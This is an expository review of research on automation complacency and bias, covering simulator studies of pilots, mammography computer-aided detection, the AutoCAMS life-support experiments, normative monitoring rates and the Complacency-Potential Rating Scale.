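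Mind wandering, or thinking about something other than the task, is harder to separate from complacency. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an airport approach in a simulator and answered questions at set times about what they were thinking. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they didn't need to interact with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of using the free time to plan the rest of the flight. Mind wandering may also explain some of the inattention in the 1997 study by Singh and colleagues.

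Complacency might therefore cause mind wandering, by leading people to believe that the machine can run without them. Gouraud and colleagues point out that mind wandering could also make people more willing to trust the machine, and they leave the question open.

The same researchers then tested whether people's minds wander more when a machine is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 2018) had 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervise an autopilot as it steered a drone around obstacles on a radar screen. In one session the autopilot chose the wrong side for 5 of 67 groups of obstacles, and in another, on a different day, for 27. About every two minutes, participants were asked on a second screen where their attention had been.

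Participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9 for the less reliable one, and found it slightly less demanding to supervise. Their minds did not wander more with it, but they did wander more over time. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of answers in the first 10 minutes to 47% in the last 10. When participants' minds had wandered, they also rated the work as less demanding, and they had smaller pupils and blinked more, which the researchers take as signs that they were less engaged with the screen.

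Complacency depends on reliability and mind wandering did not, which suggests that the two are separate, but the evidence is weak. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability. Participants also had no other task, and they had to click a button twice for each obstacle to acknowledge what the autopilot was doing, which kept them involved. They caught about nine in ten of the autopilot's errors in both sessions, so there was little sign of complacency for mind wandering to accompany. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may need more time to develop than their novices had.

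In their eye measurements, the length of people's fixations and the frequency of their eye movements did not differ detectably between moments when they were focused and moments when their minds wandered. Eye tracking worked well with the controllers because it can show when someone has stopped looking at the radar, but it may miss a person who keeps looking at a display while thinking about something else.

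## False alarms and missed alerts: automation bias in cockpits and clinics

In most of the experiments so far, a machine ran a process and people had to notice when it stopped working properly. Many machines only give advice, such as an alarm, a recommended procedure or a mark on an X-ray, and a person decides what to do. Automation bias can lead that person to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because no advice came (an omission error). Mosier and Skitka did much of the early work on both errors with pilots.

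### Pilots and the wrong engine

Between 1988 and 1990 the NTSB cited the improper use of checklists in several accidents. One proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that keeps track of skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that such systems might solve some problems and create others. In their simulated emergency, the automated monitoring showed severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Parasuraman and Manzey report in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that 75% of the pilots with an electronic checklist followed the wrong advice, against 25% of those with a paper one. The situation must have been confusing in itself, since a quarter of the pilots made the mistake even with paper, but the electronic checklist made the mistake much more common.

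Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During a simulated flight, the automation failed several times without any alert, and the pilots missed as many as 55% of these failures. Every pilot also shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning that the other engine indications did not support.

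When the researchers asked the pilots how they had decided to shut down an engine on a false fire warning, 67% remembered seeing other signs of fire, although the simulator had shown none. These pilots probably knew what normally accompanies an engine fire and filled in the missing signs from that knowledge. A pilot could have doubted the warning and still had reason to act on it, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine and an ignored fire may destroy the aircraft, but they did not describe deciding that way.

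False memories of this kind are a problem for accident investigators, who often have only testimony about what people checked. The pilots' results suggest that people can honestly remember a check they never made or a reading they never saw. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty may therefore have believed his implausible account of comparing the two position receivers.

The 1998 experiment also had no comparison group flying without the automation, so nobody could tell how many of the same failures the pilots would have missed without it. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on several years of this research, Skitka acknowledges that the loss of vigilance had until then been "a working assumption".

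### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, supplied the missing comparison between people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target using a joystick, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced the events and told them which button to press.

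The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of error. They had also told them that the gauges and the map were always right, which all the students with the aid still remembered at the end.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, compared with about 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. There is no baseline for the 65% because the unaided students received no instructions and so could not make commission errors.

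The comparison of omission errors is strong because both groups faced identical events, and the researchers counted a miss only if a student did not respond at all. But the rarity of unannounced events may have contributed to the misses, as in the earlier monitoring experiments. An unaided student had to find all 100 events, while an aided student who waited for announcements had only six left to find. The aid clearly caused the extra misses, but it is less clear how many came from relying on it and how many from having so few events to search for.

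Over all 100 events in the 1999 article's experiment, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The aid led to roughly 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Yet according to the article's abstract, the students without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) wrote that the gap should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

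On these averages, the aid would stop being worthwhile if it were wrong roughly one time in five. That calculation assumes that all errors matter equally and that people would treat a less reliable aid the same way. Neither is likely in a real cockpit, where one missed fire can outweigh years of slightly better performance on routine tasks and people may watch a poor aid more closely. But the calculation does show how an aid can cause serious new errors and still improve performance overall.

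Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two decision aids for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display, which showed them what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate.

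Wrong information was especially harmful when it came from the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume perfect reliability. Their groups were small, but the recommendation makes sense. A status display, unlike a command display, requires the pilot to work out the right response, and the pilot may notice while doing so that the information does not fit how the aircraft is handling.

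### Marks on a mammogram

Doctors faced a similar problem by the early 2000s, when breast-screening centres were trying out computer-aided detection. The software was meant to mark areas of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that might contain a tumour. Film readers would then interpret those areas and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. An earlier evaluation of one such product, R2 ImageChecker, found that it marked around 90% of cancers but placed about two marks on every case, so readers had to dismiss many of them.

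A British trial with 50 mammogram readers found that computer-aided detection software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But the trial included too few cancers that the software had missed to show how its failures affected readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) investigated this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and placed no marks in 9.

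Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined these cases with the software's output. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using the software in the trial. The cases might have been harder, so Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the software. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
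|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The unmarked cancers were hard to detect, which explains part of the poor result. Even the readers without the software caught fewer than half of them. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and their answers suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. When those six are excluded, readers detected 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it, but these figures rest on only five cancers.

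The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. This should have helped the readers with the software, but they did worse. A more serious possibility is that the readers with the software were less inclined to recall anyone. They also recalled fewer of the healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though the difference for those cancers was not statistically significant. A general reluctance to recall might explain the drop of 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers, but it would hardly explain a drop of 25.

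So the readers probably took the absence of marks as a sign that a woman was healthy. They had good reason to, because they had learned how far to trust the software in the earlier trial, where it did much better. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had contained 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases and only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers hid the change from the readers. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

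Unmarked films also helped readers with healthy women, whom they cleared correctly 94% of the time, compared with 88% without the software. Ordinary screening involves far more healthy women than this experiment did, so the overall balance of benefit and harm could be quite different in a clinic. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a product from the early 2000s, and its percentages cannot be applied to radiologists who use current AI. But it showed that a trial can find no average effect of an aid even when readers do worse on the cases the aid misses.

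### Three proposed causes

Parasuraman and Manzey discuss three explanations for why people rely on a machine's advice. Following advice takes less effort than finding and weighing evidence. People may also overrate the machine, believing that its analysis is better than their own or that of other instruments. Or they may treat it as a colleague and leave part of the responsibility to it, much as people in a group often work less hard than they would alone.

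In the simulated flight, students with the aid rated the task as difficult as students without it did, and reported trying equally hard. Their tracking was no better, so they did not seem to have used any saved attention on the joystick. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people use an aid to save effort. Each student tried the task in one form and had nothing to compare it with, and someone who doesn't look at a gauge may not think of this as saving effort.

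Skitka's further studies give the effort explanation some indirect support. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed the other failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in each of 18 versions of the story, which differed in the distance to an airport and in how reliable the computer and the gauges were said to be. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

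The average was 0.01, and when the two sources differed in reliability, most students went with the more reliable one. Other students, given similar stories about a car and a nuclear reactor, averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other information. If they looked at it but discounted it, they should have favoured the computer in the stories as well. Her conclusion fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention.

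But the written stories made the decision unusually easy. The students saw both readings, were told how reliable each source was and had plenty of time to think. Someone who weighs two percentages sensibly on paper may still defer to a flashing message in a cockpit. The averages also hid differences between students. In the airliner story, many leaned moderately towards the computer and many others towards the gauges.

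Students also tended to favour action, whichever source indicated it. When the computer and the gauges in the reactor story disagreed about whether to shut the reactor down, students usually sided with the one indicating a shutdown. Their average was 0.36 when the computer indicated it and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference was strongest when wrongly doing nothing could release radioactivity. It may partly explain why every pilot in the 1998 experiment shut down the engine, and why students so often followed the aid's wrong instructions, which were usually to press something.

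In the simulated flight, students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid announced 94% of the events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the students who used it put both figures at about 82% on average. This is evidence against the idea that people overrate the machine, at least in the sense of thinking it makes fewer mistakes than it does.

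Differences between the students are harder to interpret. Those who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate committed more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59), although they were right that the aid improved their accuracy overall. Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table of correlations shows that the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made, as one would expect if overrating the aid contributed to errors.

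Mammograms may leave more room than gauges for overrating the software, because a shadow on a film could be a tumour or ordinary tissue, whereas a gauge is either in the red zone or not. Readers were supposed to look at the films before the software's output. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some readers had noticed an abnormality and then reinterpreted it as harmless because the software had not marked it. Those readers would have checked the evidence and then discounted it, which Skitka's students did not do. Readers also marked the features they found suspicious, but the published comparison covers only their recall decisions, so we can't tell these readers from those who searched less carefully on films the software had not marked.

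The explanation with the strongest correlational support is that people share responsibility with the aid. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered the question after the flights, so a student who had spent an hour pressing whatever button the aid named might well have agreed simply because the statement described what had happened. The pilots' self-reports in the 1998 experiment have the same limitation. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but pilots who were careful for other reasons may also have described themselves as accountable.

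## Is it rational to check less? The life-support simulator experiments

Most of the monitoring experiments infer complacency from the failures that people missed. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A supervisor usually has several things to watch and can look at only one at a time, so checking one machine means neglecting the others. If a machine hardly ever fails, the best plan is to check it rarely. When it does fail, a supervisor following that plan will probably be looking elsewhere and may miss the failure despite having done everything right.

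Catching a failure doesn't prove that a supervisor was monitoring well either, because they may have happened to glance at the right gauge. Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted researchers to compare how often a person checks with how often an ideal supervisor would check in the same situation. Only someone who checks less often than this normative monitoring rate is complacent. Someone who checks more often is too sceptical, and someone who matches the rate is "eutactic", from the Greek for "well arranged".

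They also thought calling people complacent puts the blame in the wrong place. They write that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). If the instruments on a bridge need more looks per minute than a person can give them, even a conscientious officer will miss something.

The objection is serious for the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, because neglecting the gauges may have been the best way to manage three tasks at once. But it does little to excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had plenty of time to read the Loran-C receiver.

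### How often an ideal supervisor would look

Moray and Inagaki took their standard from the sampling theorem, a result in communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, about 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. If a gauge's needle never swings faster than one full cycle in 20 seconds, an operator therefore needs to look at it every 10 seconds. Researchers had been applying this idea to people watching instruments since the 1950s.

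The theorem gives a usable answer for a few simple dials. Three such dials need 18 looks a minute, and if each look takes a second, the supervisor has 42 seconds left for other work. Ten dials would take up the whole minute, so a supervisor who missed something on an eleventh could reasonably blame the designer.

The theorem is much harder to apply to other kinds of supervision. Many failures are abrupt, such as a valve that sticks or an antenna cable that comes loose, and a sudden jump has no top speed from which to calculate a checking rate. Some checks involve comparing several readings or opening a drug reference, which is very different from sampling the position of a needle. A supervisor also usually needs to know only whether a gauge has crossed a limit, not its whole movement, so he can wait longer to check a reading that is far from the limit.

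More seriously, the theorem ignores how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. Under the theorem, two needles that move equally fast need equally frequent checks, even if one machine fails daily and the other once a decade. Yet Moray and Inagaki's argument began with a machine that hardly ever fails.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried instead to set a standard by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks. They modelled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and found that the best way to sample the displays was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, as the usual account of complacency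 would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency being the cause of their poor performance.

The finding that reliability makes no difference seems odd given Moray and Inagaki's argument that reliability is the main reason to look less. It would make sense if the ideal supervisor had to catch every failure in time, because how often to look would then depend on how long a failure can wait, but not if the supervisor could let some failures go because looking for them isn't worth the effort. Researchers can therefore reach quite different standards for the same job, depending on what they count as a drawback.

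### What a check is worth

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. A check is worth making when

*probability of a fault × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check*

Suppose a machine gets 2% of cases wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error takes 100 minutes to put right. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes one minute. Now suppose other work is waiting, so that a minute spent checking is as bad as losing two minutes before. The check is no longer worth making, even though the machine is just as reliable and the person just as diligent. This may partly explain why people with several tasks check less.

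The answer depends heavily on the fault rate. The better of the two routines in 1993 missed 12.5% of malfunctions, and at that rate the same check would save 10 minutes. At the other extreme, suppose a system fails once in 10 million hours and a supervisor checks it every hour. A one-minute check would be worthwhile only if a failure meant losing at least about 12.5 million minutes, or nearly 24 years. The loss from an airliner crash is far greater than that, so even this check may be worthwhile, but only because of the size of a loss that the supervisor will almost certainly never see.

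The formula also assumes that the person knows the fault rate, which a reviewer may be able to learn only by checking. If the true rate is 2%, more than a third of people would see no error in their first 50 cases. Anyone who then stops checking also stops collecting evidence that could correct their estimate of the fault rate, unless errors come to light some other way. Early checks are therefore worth more than the formula implies, because they improve later decisions about whether to check.

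The formula also does not include who bears the loss. The reviewer spends the minute, but a patient, a passenger or an employer may suffer most of the loss. If only a tenth of it falls on the reviewer, a check that saves 1.6 minutes overall is worth about 10 seconds to the reviewer. Skipping the check can then be rational for the reviewer but bad for everyone else. An employer who wants more checking in such a case would do better to change the reviewer's time or incentives than to complain about attitudes.

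Two people may also skip the same check for different reasons. One doesn't see the danger, and the other sees it and accepts it. Gemma Innes-Jones proposed in 2012, in a conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, to replace the label "complacency" with the perception and tolerance of risk. In terms of the formula, the first person has misjudged the fault rate or the loss, and the second has decided that the check takes too much time or effort. Information might change the first person's behaviour but would do little to change the second's.

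People are less likely to catch a fault when they are tired or overloaded. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) modelled the effect of workload mathematically in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. In their model, an automated classifier sorts a batch of independent cases into two classes and may refer some of them to a person, who analyses them afresh and makes the final decision. The person's performance gets worse as the number of referred cases grows. Kaza and colleagues show that, for any given number of referrals, the best policy is to refer the cases where doing so reduces the expected cost most, given the classifier's observations.

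In such a model, one more check can make all the others worse, so checking every case may catch fewer errors than checking a well-chosen subset. But the policy works only if the classifier can identify its doubtful cases. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could not do this, so it would have referred nothing to the officers.

### A standard set in advance

To answer Moray and Inagaki, experimenters needed a task in which they could say beforehand exactly what a person had to look at. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm goes off and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid can offer a diagnosis.

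The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its values for 10 seconds. The computer logs every click, so the experimenters know what each person opened before accepting the aid's advice. Each fault has its own symptoms, and the experimenters worked out in advance which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt. They measure checking as the share of those readings that a person opened. This measure does not depend on whether the aid was right, so it avoids the circularity that critics of the concept of complacency had complained about.

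Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this method in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* to test a form of training. During training, the aid gave wrong diagnoses to one group but not the other. Both groups later opened fewer readings than full verification required, but the group that had seen wrong diagnoses came closer. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the experiment itself, 21% of participants followed it. In another experiment from the same laboratory that year, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% did, so neither figure should be treated as a general rate.

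In both experiments, most people who followed the wrong advice had not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. This suggested that commission errors happen simply because people who follow bad advice don't look at the evidence against it, but the next experiments complicated that explanation.

### Looking without noticing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report two experiments with engineering students. The first had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third an aid that also listed the right actions, and the fourth an aid that also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. Every student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on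 an icon that appeared about twice a minute. The experimenters told the students with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 ordinary faults over three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed one more fault at the end of the third block. Before that last fault, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall over time. They did make less use of other readings that were relevant but not strictly needed, so they seem to have learned which checks they could do without.

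Students were least thorough on the hardest checks. They opened 97.6% of the necessary information when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis. When they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The group with the most automated aid skipped more of these difficult checks than the other groups did, mainly by leaving out the interventions. It was also the only group that never had to carry out a repair plan by hand while the aid was working.

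Despite all this checking, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 who worked by hand identified the same fault correctly. The kind of aid made no significant difference. More surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review puts the share at about half.)

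Students who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted it, apparently stopping to think. Those who accepted it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students still opened the readings out of routine but no longer paid attention to them. They compare this "looking-but-not-seeing" to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view.

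The students may instead have seen the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway. A second experiment tested this with 88 students and only the most automated aid. The last diagnosis was wrong, and as soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Half of the students had already been given one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The number of correct diagnoses before the last one also varied, with the following results.

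| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 students | 3 of 22 students |
| Yes | 0 of 22 students | 2 of 22 students |

Of the 11 students who made the error, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but only one could correctly report what the readings showed. He could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the remaining four, three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related.

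This supports the idea of looking without noticing, but the evidence comes from only four people. The questions also tested memory, so a student might have noticed the low flow, accepted the diagnosis, and then reconstructed a normal reading to match it, much as some pilots remembered signs of fire that they had never seen. All but four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall all the necessary readings. This is only limited evidence against the memory explanation, because a contradiction that changes someone's decision is easier to remember than a reading that didn't seem to matter. The timing data from the first experiment are better evidence because they don't depend on memory.

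### How far this answers the objection

The AutoCAMS studies partly meet Moray and Inagaki's demand. They record checking directly and compare it with a standard set in advance, but that standard was full verification of every diagnosis, which is not the same as the best use of a busy person's time. A student who opened 92% of the necessary readings may therefore still have been eutactic, meaning that they checked as often as was optimal.

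By a rough calculation, checking every diagnosis in the first experiment of 2012 may have taken more time than it saved. The aid was wrong in one diagnosis out of 19, and students with an aid took between 21 and 28 seconds on average to go from the alarm to a repair order. Suppose that 15 of those seconds went on checking, and that a check always caught an error. Nineteen checks would then take nearly five minutes and prevent one wrong repair. A wrong repair added at least a minute, plus the time to find the real fault, and the student had to control the system manually throughout.

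The students' results over the whole period also support this. Those with an aid were right about nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults, and 57% of them were right about the last fault, which works out to about 98% overall. Those who worked by hand were right about 91% of the time. Relying heavily on the aid was therefore a good policy if all faults mattered equally. When the students cut back on checking, they sensibly dropped unnecessary readings first and then the most laborious steps.

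There are also good reasons not to excuse the participants who skipped checks. They didn't know that the aid would be wrong only once in 19 cases, and they had been told to check every time. In a real capsule, a wrong repair would have lost oxygen as well as time. In most workplaces, a supervisor who privately decides that required checks aren't worth making has still broken the rules, even if he is right about their value.

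The students who looked without noticing are the hardest for Moray and Inagaki's argument to explain. By a standard based on how often people look, these students were not complacent. Yet they spent all the time that checking required and gained nothing from it, which does not seem rational. A defender of their rationality could reply that thinking about a reading also takes effort, and that the students clicked because they had to but skipped the thinking because nobody could see whether they did it. That may well be true, but then the standard for an ideal supervisor would have to specify how carefully to look as well as how often, and the sampling theorem doesn't cover how carefully.

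The effect of experiencing failures is also ambiguous. In the second experiment, 20% of the students who had experienced no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had experienced one at the start. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Someone who believes in complacency can say that the failure made people less complacent. Moray and Inagaki could say that a wrong diagnosis at the very start is good evidence that the aid is unreliable, so it was rational for people to check more.

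The students' later behaviour fits the second explanation less well. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered as the aid made more correct diagnoses. If they had been adjusting their checking to their estimate of the aid's reliability, they should have checked less as their trust returned, but they kept checking almost everything until the end. Perhaps the failure had given them a habit of checking that no longer depended on trust, although a session of about two hours can't show whether the habit would last for months.

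### The integrated model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combines the research on monitoring and on decision aids in one model. In this model, a person's personality and attitudes to technology combine with how reliable a system is, how consistently it behaves and how much of the work it takes over. Together these produce a complacency potential, which is a tendency to be less attentive with that particular system. The term also appears in the names of questionnaires that are meant to measure the part of this tendency that a person brings to any machine.

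Whether a person's potential for complacency shows in their behaviour depends on the task context, such as the workload and the number of competing tasks, and on the person's state at the time, including fatigue. When conditions are unfavourable, the potential turns into a bias in attention, and the person checks too little or looks without taking in what is there. This leads to an omission or commission error only if the machine fails while the person is inattentive, so someone can be complacent for years without an accident.

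Two feedback loops feed the outcome back into the potential. In the positive loop, the machine works, so the person checks less without consequence, which encourages them to check even less. Some researchers call the result "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, a failure reduces trust and makes the person more careful. A reliable machine keeps the positive loop running and rarely triggers the negative one.

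The positive loop can also occur without a machine. Aerossurance describes a near miss involving railway track workers near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. That morning, the team had walked back from the work site while trains were running and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. They agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. The first walk was weak evidence that the route was safe, because people usually get through even a dangerous walk unharmed.

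The AutoCAMS results support the negative loop better than the positive one. A single failure had a large effect on trust and checking, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Without a failure, trust rose as the positive loop predicts, but students' checking of the necessary readings did not decline from block to block in either of the 2012 experiments. A longer run of correct diagnoses also did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one. Among those with no earlier failure, fewer accepted it after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference is too small to mean much. The positive loop may need weeks or years to affect checking, which it had on the Royal Majesty, or the students' instructions may have limited its effect.

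In the model, the effect of any one factor depends on the others, which explains why studies of complacency disagree so often. This also makes the model hard to refute. If a reliable machine produces no complacency in an experiment, the workload may have been too low or the participants too careful by nature, and the model does not specify how strong each influence should be. It also has no standard for how often a person should check the machine, so it would not distinguish someone who sensibly moves attention to more urgent work from someone who drifts into neglect.

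## The first complacency questionnaire, 1993

Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for some people becoming complacent more easily than others, and such differences seemed necessary to explain the early simulator results. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures on average, but up to half of these participants caught none in one block of the session.

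Some of that spread may have been luck. If a block contained only 16 malfunctions, people supervising the better of the two routines had two failures to find. Someone with a one-in-three chance of catching each failure would miss both about 44% of the time, so nearly half the group could score zero even if everyone were equally attentive. Luck is a poorer explanation for people with the worse routine, who would have had seven failures to find and, with the same chance of catching each, would miss them all only about 6% of the time.

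To find out whether some people are more prone to complacency than others, the same three researchers introduced the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (CPRS) in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993). The questionnaire asks about people's attitudes to common automated devices.

### Why potential is separate from behaviour

Singh and colleagues begin with an incident from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Air traffic control had told a crew to cross a point at 24,000 feet, and the crew had programmed this into the flight computer. During the descent the captain entered a new cruising speed, which deleted the altitude restriction. The pilots had different pages of the computer open, and neither page showed altitude restrictions. The aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain thought the crew's confidence in the computer had made them "moderately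 complacent".

The crew presumably had the same confidence on many earlier flights that went well. Singh and colleagues therefore proposed that overconfidence creates only a potential for complacency, which may turn into complacent behaviour when combined with conditions such as heavy workload, fatigue, poor communication or inexperience with the equipment. For example, a pilot might skip items on a take-off checklist for years without harm before one of the skipped items matters.

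A questionnaire can measure a person's potential for complacency before anything goes wrong. But the idea of such a potential is as hard to refute as the 2010 model, because someone who scores high and still monitors well may not have met the conditions that lead to complacency.

Singh and colleagues also attributed the attitude to premature cognitive commitment, but people form such a commitment to a particular device. Someone who has learned to trust cash machines has not yet formed a view of a simulated engine monitor. The questionnaire can therefore predict behaviour in the simulator only if attitudes carry over from one machine to another, as the researchers assumed they do.

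### From 100 statements to 16

Singh and colleagues wrote 100 statements about the benefits and drawbacks of automation, drawing on incident reports, existing questionnaires about computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports chose 20 of the statements. Four of the 20 were unscored fillers, included to check that people were answering conscientiously, so some accounts, including MITRE's review, describe a scale of 20 items and others describe one of 16.

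People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with scoring reversed for statements unfavourable to automation. One item reads: "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others concern medical scans, automatic landing systems, library card catalogues and video recorders. Total scores range from 16 to 80. The 139 students at the Catholic University of America who took the final version averaged 57.7, or about 3.6 per item, which is mildly favourable to automation.

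A high score is supposed to indicate overconfidence, but the items can't distinguish it from justified confidence. A student who believes that CT scans give reliable diagnoses gets a higher score for complacency potential whether or not the belief is correct. The published items also barely cover checking. The closest is a statement about worrying, when passing a police speed trap, that the car's cruise control may not be working properly.

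### Sorting the items into factors

The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups among the 16 items. The method starts from the correlations between every pair of items. If people who agree with one statement about banking also tend to agree with two others, the three may reflect a single underlying attitude, or factor. The aim is to account for most of the correlations with a small number of factors. Each item gets a loading on each factor, which indicates how closely the item is related to that factor. The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them.

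A common rule is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue is greater than 1. The eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in people's answers the factor accounts for, with one item's worth of variation as the unit. Five factors met this rule and together accounted for 53% of the variation. The largest had an eigenvalue of 3.05, or 19% of the total for 16 items. It consisted of four general statements such as "I often use automated devices", and Singh and colleagues named it general automation. They considered the other four factors to be components of complacency and named them confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

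Descriptions of the CPRS as a four-factor scale leave out its largest factor, and so does the published list of items, which gives only the 12 that belong to the other four. The total score still includes the general items, although the paper concludes that complacency potential can be distinguished from general attitudes to automation.

The names of the factors are also debatable. The safety factor has two items, the one about depositing money and one about programming a video recorder to tape a television show. A statement that automatic landing systems have made flying safer is under confidence, and one that computers have made bank transactions safer is under trust. MITRE reports similar results from a further 175 undergraduates, which is some evidence that the groups did not arise by chance in the first sample.

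### How consistent the answers were

If several items measure the same attitude, people's answers to them should rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha expresses how far they do. For a scale of *k* items,

*alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)*

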